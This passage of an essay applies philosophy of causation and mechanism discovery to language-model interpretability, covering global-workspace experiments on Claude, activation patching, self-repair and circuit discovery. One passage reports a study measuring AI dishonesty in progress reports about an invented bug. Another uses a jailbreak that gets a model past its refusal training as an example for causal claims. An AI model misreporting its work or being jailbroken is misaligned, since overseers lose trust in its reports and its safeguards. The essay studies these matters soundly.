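1. At a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activation *h* would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones.
2. They average these effects over a thousand prompts, which gives one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer.
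3. They compute *W* × *J* × *h* (apart from a rescaling), where *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token.

The highest-scoring words are those the activation would, on average, lead the model to say now or later. Averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The calculation also gives every token a direction at each layer. The *J-space* consists of the activations one can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

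### What the experiments found

The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we would expect them to affect what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer", and when they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

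They then asked whether other parts of the activation could have done the same. They recorded the model's activations for various concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. After they scaled both parts to equal size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder. The construction of the lens did not guarantee this result.

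To test deliberate control, the researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", although neither number was in the text. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling it to think about the concept, but more often than not mentioning it at all, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one.

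To test reasoning, they used prompts with an unspoken step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, 70% of swaps changed the answer as expected in Sonnet 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The spider direction might itself contain a trace of "8", but swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

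They also located the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied them. On 90 prompts, the J-space part of these averages changed the answer in 61% of cases, and the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers held the J-space part at its original value, the remainder changed the answer in 6% of cases.

The evidence that many processes can use the same content is more mixed. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept, and swaps of numbers failed especially often. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may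 handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may miss the directions the model uses for them. Either could be true, but because both explanations are available, a failed swap is only weak evidence against the theory.

The contrast with automatic activities is clearer. The model read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When questioned, it said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy to near zero on questions with an unspoken step, but had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging a text's sentiment.

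Gurnee and colleagues also looked for structural signs of a workspace. Meaningful words appear in the lens from about 38% of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. Within that range, they identified attention heads that copy J-space content especially strongly and faithfully. They planted concepts in the model's activations and asked it to report what it detected. Ablating the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

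Something like ignition appears at the start of the same range. The researchers gave the model blends of two countries' input representations in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about the 38% point, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This result is stronger evidence because the main measurement did not use the lens. As for capacity, when the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of them at any moment, and only one or two at a single layer.

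### What remains untested

The theory starts from separate specialised processors, but Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the rest of the model consists of them. They also don't know what causes a piece of information to enter the J-space. They observed some competition for entry but have not established that it resembles competition in the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition had not yet been shown, and the experiment with blended countries came afterwards. They now regard the J-space as limited in capacity, though perhaps not in the same way as the human workspace. A further test would be to show a model images of increasing contrast. The J-space should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers respond gradually.

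Their complete commentary, in the Anthropic-invited collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposes other tests that neuroscientists use on people. One requires holding information across a gap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of words between them varies. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Another test, which contrasts patterns between neighbouring items with the pattern of a whole sequence, is still only a proposal.

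Transformer workspaces are already known to differ from the human one in some ways. Neurons in the human workspace sustain a thought by sending signals round in loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. The transformer's workspace also uses the same neurons as the rest of its processing, while Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to have specialised ones. And a transformer can access any earlier point in the text, so it avoids much of the work that human working memory has to do.

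### How good is the analogy?

The missing loops belong to what Hesse calls the negative analogy, and how much they weaken the comparison depends on whether loops are essential. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a stack of layers can substitute for repeated cycles for a limited number of steps, and that the model can continue for longer by writing text and reading it back. They say they don't know whether the difference affects any of the theory's functional predictions. Some rival theories of consciousness treat loops as essential, so under those theories the absence of loops would make the comparison fail.

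The theory does supply the prior association that Bartha asks for. In the brain, a shared workspace is supposed to explain why reportable information is also available for reasoning. Finding that the two go together in Claude as well is some evidence of a similar arrangement, but only if the same sort of connection holds there. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, doubt that the experiments settle this. They separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

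- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
- The stream has the structure of a global workspace, including separate processors that all receive its contents.

They think the evidence strongly supports the claim about availability but leaves it uncertain whether there is a unified stream. The lens selects directions that affect future words, so one might expect them to have large effects inside the model even if each worked in its own way. The attention heads that copy J-space content are the right kind of evidence for a shared mechanism, but the reported scores are averages, so each head might copy only part of that content. The lens also has one direction per token, but the model may compute with concepts that have no single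 token, such as "sheepdog". The J-space might therefore be a rough approximation of the real workspace, if there is one.

Gurnee and colleagues used training to test the link between report and reasoning. If a model reasons with the same representations it would use to speak, changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when uninterrupted. They trained Haiku 4.5 to discuss ethical principles when asked to reflect in the middle of a task. They then gave it cases in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked only for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On a second benchmark, removal reversed only part of the improvement. Whewell would probably have welcomed this result, since the effects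 of training are a different class of fact from the effects of swapping activations. The result supports a connection between report and reasoning, but not the rest of the theory.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, a hostile essay, calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". It also objects that experiments on language models are very hard to control, and that earlier Anthropic results on "introspection" may have had simpler interpretations. The charge of unfalsifiability seems fair if someone takes the J-space as evidence of experience, because no result described here would show that experience was absent. It is less convincing against the functional claim, which the experiments could have contradicted. The remainder of each concept could have affected reports as much as the J-space part did, and the Spanish passage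 could have continued in French.

Another concern is that Anthropic tested its own models and chose the commentators, two of whom helped develop the theory. However, the company has released its code, and the invited commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some findings on a model with public weights.

Norton would ask which facts about transformers make the comparison a good one. Every layer reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers, so a result stored in a common format is available to all later layers. The model can act only by producing tokens, which makes a format tied to words convenient. Apart from any comparison with the brain, these facts give some reason to expect widely shared, word-like representations, and the swaps and ablations are evidence for such representations whether or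 not Baars was right about people. The comparison matters more for claims that the experiments have not tested, such as the claim that a single mechanism controls entry to the workspace. For those claims, researchers rely on the analogy much as physicists did when they inferred from the behaviour of sound that light must have a medium.

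## Can an experiment establish a cause without precedent?

When a researcher swaps one activation for another and the model's answer changes, the researcher can tell that the swap made the difference without an analogy with the brain. Mill called this kind of reasoning the method of difference. Suppose an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the cases otherwise differ in only one circumstance, which is present only where the effect occurs. Mill concludes that this circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it, unless it is a result of the effect. We know in this way, for example, that a gunshot killed a man who was in perfect health a moment before.

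The method needs only two cases, and neither has to resemble anything seen before. If changing one activation makes the unexplained strings of digits disappear from a model's answer, the original activation was at least part of their cause, even if no model has ever produced such strings before. But philosophers disagree about whether two cases can ever be enough to establish a cause.

### One case or many

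Philosophers traditionally read Hume as holding that a spark causes a fire only if fires regularly follow sparks in similar circumstances. The claim that a particular spark caused a fire is then partly about other sparks and fires, so nobody could establish it from a single case. Carl Hempel's covering-law view, from the 1940s, similarly requires an explanation of the fire to deduce it from a general law and the particular circumstances. Hume did allow that one careful experiment can reveal a cause, but only because wider experience has taught us to expect similar causes to have similar effects.

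In the 1920s, the American philosopher Curt Ducasse reversed this order. He defined the cause of a particular change as the only other change that occurred in its immediate surroundings just before it. Laws come later, when people notice that similar changes have had similar causes. In one of his examples, he places a wrapped parcel on a desk in front of his students. When he puts his hand on it, one end begins to glow. The students say that whatever he did to the parcel made it glow, although they have never seen a parcel do this.

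Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Causality and Determination* (1971) that an effect comes from its cause, and that this implies nothing about other cases. Someone who catches a disease from a patient can know where it came from without believing that everyone who meets such a patient falls ill. She also thought that we often simply see causation, for example when one thing pushes another or knocks it over. Le Poidevin argues in *Hume and the 'secret connexion'* (2021) that Hume's account of causation conflicts with his account of how we acquire the idea of it, and that we need causation between individual events to explain our experience.

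Ducasse's parcel shows that people make causal judgements about effects they have never seen before, but it is less clear that they do so without help from other experience. When his hand moved, somebody in the room also breathed, and perhaps a cloud passed the window. The students ignored these events because they knew that such things don't light up parcels. If the parcel had contained a timer, they would have been wrong about the cause. Anscombe's patient similarly knows that diseases spread by contact.

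Donald Davidson proposed a compromise in 1967. If one event caused another, some law covers both, but we can know that the first caused the second without knowing the law, which may describe them in quite different terms. This fits trained networks well, because known arithmetic produces every output, however strange the behaviour. Even someone who insists on regularities or laws can therefore accept that the change removed the digits in this run. They can still object to a more ambitious description that attributes the digits to a "hidden message" feature, because no known law connects the two and a pair of runs isn't enough to establish one.

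### What counts as an intervention

The method of difference assumes that the two cases differ in only one respect, but changing one thing usually changes others too. The philosopher James Woodward made the requirement more precise in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything not on the causal path from X to Y stays fixed at some value. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle would not start one, because falling air pressure causes both the drop in the reading and the storm.

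Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote his four conditions for I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y. Activation patching meets them if X is the activation and Y is the model's output:

1. *I causes X.* Overwriting the activation gives it a new value.
2. *I acts as a switch for all the other causes of X.* Once the researcher has overwritten the activation, earlier layers no longer affect its value.
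3. *Every route from I to Y goes through X.* The researcher edits nothing else, so any effect on the output has to start from this activation.
4. *I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a route that bypasses X.* The runs with and without the patch use the same prompt, weights and random choices, so these can't explain a difference between them.

However, Woodward's definition requires only one intervention that changes the output, which is a low standard for a network. Overwriting almost any activation with large enough numbers turns the answer into nonsense and removes the digits, so almost every component is a cause of the digits by this definition. Knowing which changes have which effects is more informative. If replacing a component's activation with one from a prompt that produced no digits removes the digits but leaves the rest of the answer intact, the component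 probably has a more specific connection to them.

Patching also meets the definition only for the activation as a whole. Suppose the researcher's claim is about a feature, such as a plan to take notes. The replacement activation comes from another prompt and may carry other information about that prompt, such as its topic or length. The patch could then affect the output even if the supposed plan played no role, which would break the third condition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that an effect may reflect the procedure itself, meaning where the patch comes from, how the researcher inserts it and how strong it is. Zhang and Nanda's peak looks like an example, because it appeared when they used noise but mostly disappeared when they swapped the subject.

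### From a cause to a component

A cause of a behaviour is not always part of the mechanism that produces it. The philosopher Carl Craver studied how neuroscientists tell the difference. For example, a certain roundworm backs away when something touches its head. To find out whether a particular neuron belongs to the mechanism, experimenters can remove the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away. They can also touch the worm's head and see whether the neuron fires. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver based a criterion called mutual manipulability on such pairs of experiments. By this criterion, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour of the whole if intervening on the part can change the behaviour and intervening on the behaviour can change what the part does.

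Researchers do much the same with networks. They ablate a component and watch the output, and they give the model a prompt that produces the behaviour and record the component's activity.

Craver meant "intervening" in Woodward's sense, and Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can intervene on the whole in that sense. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches them. The folding consists of events in certain cells, which release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The leaves can't fold differently unless something in these cells is different, so a touch changes the folding and the cells together. This violates Woodward's third condition, which requires the touch to affect the cells through the folding. The same is true of anything else that makes the leaves fold. Therefore, if parts and wholes don't cause each other, Craver's criterion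 implies that no part belongs to any mechanism.

Scientists perform experiments of this kind all the time, so the argument must go wrong somewhere, according to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a blog post in Craver's defence. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, suggest that the mistake was in how philosophers had described the experiments. They treat the behaviour as a process with an input and an output. An experimenter who touches the worm's head intervenes on the input, not on the whole retreat, and the neuron lies causally between the touch and the movement. In their view, four results are jointly enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism:

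- Inhibiting the part while the input is present changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- The part is active when the input produces the output.
- The activity in the intervention experiments is of the same kind as the activity that the input causes, and the two overlap in strength.

The requirement that the activities match rules out some experiments whose success is misleading. Touching the worm with a hair makes the neuron fire faster but can't kill it. Extreme stimulation can kill it by making it fire too fast, so the neuron's death isn't part of the worm's response to touch. Steering a feature far beyond its normal range, as Anthropic did with the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, fails the same requirement.

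Like Anscombe, Craver and colleagues think that causes produce their effects, and they treat a successful intervention as evidence of production, not as what causation consists in. Critics reply that Craver and colleagues have turned the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees but thinks this does no harm to mechanistic explanation, whose power she attributes to good methods for investigating complicated causal structures. Baumgartner and Gebharter preferred to keep a separate, non-causal relation, which they infer when it best explains why one can manipulate part and whole through each other but can't change the whole without also disturbing its parts. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* warns that such interventions don't settle which parts are relevant without further restrictions.

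Şerban's conclusion seems acceptable for neural networks, because someone who finds that an attention head carries a name from the prompt to the answer has learned what they wanted to know, whatever they call the relation.

*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) raises two other objections that matter more in practice. The first is that all four results can hold for a part that never transmits anything from input to output. Suppose that a component responds to the user's request only in long prompts but affects the digits only in short ones, where something else activates it. A researcher who records the component on long prompts, then ablates it on some short prompts and stimulates it on others, could obtain all four results even though the request never affects the digits through this component. The remedy is to keep the background the same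 throughout, hold the other routes fixed and check whether changing the input still changes the output. This is easier in a network than in a worm, because the researcher can freeze every other component at the value it had in a run with the original input.

Their other objection is that the new criterion can't exclude anything. Craver had used mutual manipulability to exclude parts that merely accompany a behaviour. For example, blood flow in the brain increases during mental tasks, but people can still do the tasks if an experimenter prevents the increase, so he didn't count it as part of the mechanism. Under the new criterion, a part that fails a test might still belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues accept this because of cases like the kidneys. Removing one healthy kidney hardly changes the composition of the blood, since the other takes over, even though the removed kidney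 had been helping to filter it.

### Two components that each suffice

Suppose a toy network prints digits whenever at least one of two components, A and B, is active. The prompt could activate both, or it could activate A, with B becoming active only if A is inactive. The last row of the table describes a run in which the researcher removes A but holds B at the value it had before the removal.

| Experiment | Both normally active | B is a backup |
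|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | digits | digits |
| Remove A | digits | digits |
| Remove B | digits | digits |
| Remove both | no digits | no digits |
| Remove A and freeze B | digits | no digits |

The two components together are the whole mechanism, but the network still produces digits when either one is removed. A researcher who ablates them one at a time therefore wrongly concludes that neither matters. Removing both reveals the mistake, and freezing B then shows which arrangement the network uses.

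The error comes from treating a single ablation as the whole test, not from the method of difference. Mill used that method to infer that a circumstance matters when removing it takes the effect away. The opposite inference, that a circumstance is irrelevant if the effect survives without it, belongs to what he called the method of agreement, and he warned that it is unreliable when an effect can have several causes. Woodward's definition correctly counts A as a cause, because it holds the other variables fixed "at some value". If we hold B silent, removing A makes the digits disappear.

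The full test takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers who don't know which components might stand in for each other can't try every combination on a large model, so they have to guess or sample. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for instance, tests whether a model's ability to recover from corrupted inputs depends on particular attention heads. Each layer has eight heads, and the experimenters disabled four, six or all eight at once by making them attend equally to everything earlier in the text. They tried three random selections of each size in every layer. There are 70 ways to choose four heads from eight, so three selections could easily miss an important group.

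### Self-repair in language models

Real networks behave somewhat like the toy one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a language model and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is how much it contributes to the answer's score if later layers don't react, with its total effect, which is how much the score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. If the direct effect is 10 and the total effect is 3, later layers have made up for 7. In their experiments, the compensation typically restored around 70% of the original output.

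Some training procedures randomly switch off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. This model had no such training, so it's surprising that ablation harmed its performance so little. Ablating a layer affected only a few later layers, which makes it more practical to look for whatever compensates for the loss.

Compensation can occur without another component taking over the job. McGrath and colleagues also found late layers that reduce the score of the most likely token. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of "Paris" and a later layer responds by subtracting 4. If the researcher removes the head, the later layer no longer subtracts 4, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10.

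*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this work to individual heads and to text typical of training data. For each head, the experimenters took the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest and replaced its output with its output on other text. Many later layers in several models showed some self-repair, but it was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied between heads. A small set of neurons did most of the erasing.

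If an ablation has little effect, the component may have been idle, another component may have replaced it, or a later layer may have had less to erase. The researcher can't tell which from the output alone, so they also have to record what the rest of the network did during the ablation, then freeze whatever changed and repeat the ablation.

### What each kind of evidence permits

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each of which requires stronger evidence than the one below. Correlational evidence comes from observation, interventional evidence comes from changing something, and counterfactual evidence concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to a model's refusal of harmful requests. In their example, someone has "jailbroken" the model by finding a prompt that gets round its training to refuse.

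| Evidence | Question | One may say | One may not yet say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Do certain activations accompany refusal? | "An observer can decode refusal from this layer." | "The model represents refusal here," or "This layer computes refusal." |
| Interventional | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | "Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions we tested." | "This is *the* refusal mechanism," or "It will also work against new jailbreaks." |
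| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | "In this run, that change would have caused a refusal." | "The same change would work on other prompts." |

A correlation between an activation and a refusal is weak evidence that the activation causes the refusal, because something else, such as a hostile tone in the request, may cause both. Intervening on the activation can rule this out. But the intervention shows only that changing the activation is enough to shift the model's behaviour on average, and other routes may be equally able to produce a refusal.

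Joshi and colleagues hold counterfactual claims to Pearl's standard, which requires inferring every hidden circumstance that affected the actual case, making the change, and working out the result with those circumstances held fixed. They argue that activation patching only makes the change, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional.

This criticism seems too strict when the claim is about an activation. If the researcher has saved the prompt, the weights and the random choices, no hidden circumstances remain, and rerunning the model with that activation changed shows what would have happened. The criticism is fair when the claim is about a feature, such as the model recognising a request as harmful. To find out what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised this, the researcher has to know which activations amount to the recognition and what else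 would have been different, and rerunning the model can't show either.

They also tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim too much. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 186 claims from 50 papers, and about half were open to a stronger reading than the evidence supported. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 16% needed corrections, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared. But the classification depended heavily on verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use without meaning anything causal, so the study is better evidence of loose wording than of false conclusions.

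### Does the experiment depend on precedent after all?

Even a simple patching experiment relies on assumptions that the researcher learned elsewhere, such as that the two runs differ only in the patch and its consequences, and that nothing in the network cancels the effect. Experience with computers supports the first assumption, though not perfectly, since a machine may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. On the second, Baumgartner and Gebharter note that Craver's criterion assumes that experimenters have cancelled any compensating responses. Self-repair is such a response, and researchers had to discover it before they could control for it.

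Another assumption is that the parts are separable. Researchers often ablate whole attention heads because the program defines them as units, but many heads may share one job, or one head may do many jobs. Features can also be hard to separate. Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether a model treats sentiment separately from topic unless one sometimes changes without the other. If every angry prompt in the experiment is about politics, a direction labelled "anger" might equally well represent politics.

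The inputs also have to be representative. A pair of runs concerns one prompt, but the researcher wants to know why the model prints digits in general. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and circuits that account for a behaviour on the test prompts but do so poorly on others. Craver and colleagues' account has a similar limit, since it covers particular events and they leave its extension to types of event for later. Before testing other prompts, a researcher can judge which ones are relevantly similar only from experience of what tends to affect such models' behaviour.

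The researcher relies on experience of how computers run programs, how ablations go wrong and how prompts vary. This isn't precedent in the sense that Hume's argument about singular effects requires, because it includes no earlier cases of such digits with known causes. A chemist who heats an unknown powder relies on experience of thermometers in the same way. So an experiment can establish a cause that has no precedent, but only by drawing on past experience of other things.

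Researchers' assumptions about which parts of a network are separable and which prompts are alike come from mechanisms they already understood. These assumptions are least reliable for an unfamiliar mechanism, where researchers need them most, because it may divide the network differently. Researchers can test them on the model itself by ablating components together, freezing any that compensate, and varying the prompts. Such tests make the conclusion "this activation produces the digits in prompts like these" fairly secure. But researchers can't learn from them what the activation represents, or which of the model's many activations they should have changed in the first place.

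## Where do hypotheses about unfamiliar mechanisms come from?

A researcher who can change any activation in a network still needs a hypothesis about the mechanism to decide which activation to change and what to expect. If researchers could propose only mechanisms that were already understood, their experiments could confirm those mechanisms in new places but would rarely uncover an unfamiliar one.

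Philosophers of biology have studied how scientists form hypotheses about unfamiliar mechanisms. Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, names three strategies: schema instantiation, modular subassembly, and forward or backward chaining. They differ in how much a scientist has to know beforehand.

### Strategies from biology

A schema is an outline of a mechanism in which some roles are still empty, and schema instantiation means finding what fills them. In *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, Darden and Craver trace this strategy through the 1950s and 1960s, when molecular biologists and biochemists worked out how cells build proteins. In the outline, DNA determines the order of the units in RNA, which determines the order of amino acids in a protein. The scientists had to find the molecules that carried out each step. Similarly,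 someone who suspects that a model's unexplained digits are notes could borrow an outline from computer memory, where one part writes a value, another holds it and a third reads it later. They would then look for something in the model that fills each role.

Modular subassembly forms a hypothesis by combining parts that scientists already understand into a new arrangement, so only the parts need a precedent. For example, GPT-2's name mover heads copy a name from earlier in the text. A researcher might guess that similar heads copy digits when a model has to reuse them, and that these heads work with other known components in a way nobody has seen before.

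In chaining, researchers start from a known stage of a mechanism and work out what must come before or after it, given what the parts involved can do. In 1955, Francis Crick argued that RNA has places where hydrogen bonds can form but no hollows shaped to hold amino acids. He concluded that some unknown molecule must carry each amino acid to its place. Biochemists tracing the path of amino acids into proteins soon found such a molecule, transfer RNA. Crick could make this guess from his knowledge of chemical bonds, without an earlier example of such a carrier.

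If a transformer's answer at the end of a prompt depends on a name that occurs only at the beginning, some attention head must have carried information about the name forward, because no other component moves information between positions. This holds however strange the behaviour is. But researchers can learn less about a network this way than about a cell, because hydrogen bonds form under the same conditions everywhere, whereas what each head does depends on training. They therefore know that information about the name reached the answer, but not whether it was the name itself, its position or something else about it.

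Only schema instantiation needs a whole mechanism as a precedent, but all three strategies draw on a stock of things already understood. Darden's *Discovering Mechanisms* makes that stock explicit by sketching a computer system for finding mechanisms. The system contains a simulator, a library of schemas and components, and a program that proposes, evaluates and revises mechanisms. It aims to move from how something could possibly work to how it actually works. It could combine its components in a vast number of ways, but a new kind of component would have to come from outside the library.

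### Experiments without a theory

New kinds can come from exploratory experimentation, a term that Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent introduced independently in the 1990s. In this kind of work, scientists vary the conditions systematically to see what changes, without a theory that predicts the outcome. In the 1730s, for example, the French chemist Charles Dufay found that gold leaf repelled by rubbed glass was attracted to rubbed resin. He tried many other substances, and each behaved either like glass or like resin. He could now distinguish two kinds of electricity without knowing what electricity was, and later theories had to explain the distinction. Elliott (2007) treats nanoscale research as a present-day example.

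A researcher could explore the digits by varying the length, topic and language of the prompt and charting when digits appear. Each run takes little compute, so the chart could cover thousands of prompts. It might reveal a pattern that nobody would have thought of testing, such as digits appearing only in answers that refer back to an earlier list. The researcher doesn't need a particular mechanism in mind, but still needs background knowledge to choose what to vary, because there are too many possibilities to try them all.

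### Curve detectors

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying trained networks with the discovery strategies of the life sciences. Researchers divide a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system (localisation), and rebuild the system from those parts (recomposition).

Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. For neurons in the first five layers, Olah's team generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as detectors of lines, colour contrasts and curves. They then followed the connections of the curve detectors back towards the input, which is backward chaining, though they did not call it that. Early neurons that respond to fine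 stripes feed neurons that respond to rudimentary lines. These feed detectors of lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit contains about 50,000 weights, but the description takes only a few sentences.

Generated images can mislead, partly because researchers have much freedom in making and interpreting them. Olah's team therefore also recorded the neurons' responses to ordinary photographs. The neurons might still have been detecting particular curved objects, so the team tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The neurons responded to the curves whatever their colour or filling. One of the team then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the description, and the new network responded to the same images much as InceptionV1 did.

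Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. That seems right, although the hand-built network mainly shows that the described arrangement *can* detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the arrangement comes from the connections the team had traced.

The curve circuit is less impressive as a discovery of something unfamiliar, because neuroscientists had known for decades about cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. Olah's team also borrowed from systems biology the idea of a motif, a small pattern of connections that recurs in a network.

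Kästner and Crook also discuss a more surprising behaviour in CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, which ordinary testing had given no reason to expect. The researchers could explain this once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

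Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that even methods that learn concepts from data cannot work without theoretical assumptions. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a model's activations, without being given a list of concepts. But the same activations can be written as sums in endlessly many ways, so the method needs a rule for preferring one of them. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction and that only a few features are active at a time.

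Some autoencoders keep only the strongest features in each activation, on the further assumption that weak features are rarely important. Suppose three features have strengths of 5, 3 and 0.2, and the autoencoder keeps the first two. If the next layer multiplies the third by 100 and leaves the others unchanged, the third feature contributes 20, more than the other two together, but the description omits it.

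Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers may choose such assumptions because they have reason to believe them or because the results will be easier to understand. Ease of understanding is not evidence that an explanation is true. The assumptions are most likely to fail for an unfamiliar mechanism. For example, if a network stored the hour as a point on a circle, a sparse autoencoder might return a separate feature for each hour, and the researcher could miss the circular structure.

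Researchers also have to decide how precise the description should be and how to measure its precision. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a rough description may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a more precise one. A researcher who settles for a rough description may unknowingly leave out the unfamiliar part of the mechanism.

### One task, several mechanisms

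Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question a different assumption, that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. Researchers who want to find a circuit usually choose a task and collect several hundred examples of it. For each example, a program scores how much every connection between components contributes to the answer. It then averages the scores across examples and keeps just enough of the highest-scoring connections to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. This procedure always returns one circuit, even if the model handles some examples differently from the rest.

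To see what happens in that case, Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks. In arithmetic, the model completes sums such as "10 + 50 =". In entity binding, it reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a particular box. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

(circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and the empty circuit is the model with all its components ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that is no better than the empty circuit scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, circuits made of 5% of the connections had these scores:

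| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The circuit from the mixed examples did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Only 28% of its connections belonged to both single-task circuits, while 15% belonged only to the arithmetic circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding one. It was therefore mostly two circuits combined, but its high scores didn't show this. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour could easily mistake two mechanisms for one in the same way, because they wouldn't know there were two to separate.

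Rai and colleagues then looked for several mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the faithfulness of the circuit for recalling the first object in a list dropped from 0.93 on that task to 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth. When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other circuit's mechanism, so the seven pairs in which neither transferred are the best evidence of distinct mechanisms.

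Their remedy is to group the examples before looking for circuits. They record which connections matter in each example, compress this record to 20 numbers and group similar examples with a standard clustering program. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, the program formed seven groups, each with examples from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of these pairs, the circuits found for the groups clearly divided the variants between them, and in a fifth they did so weakly. Random groups produced a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

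The method assumes that examples with similar scores share a mechanism, instead of assuming that a task has only one. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the scores reflect the mechanism and on the settings of the clustering program. For the variants of a single task, they also told the program how many groups to form, because it otherwise formed too many. Nobody could specify that number for a behaviour whose variants were unknown. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, and someone still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

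### Agents that test descriptions

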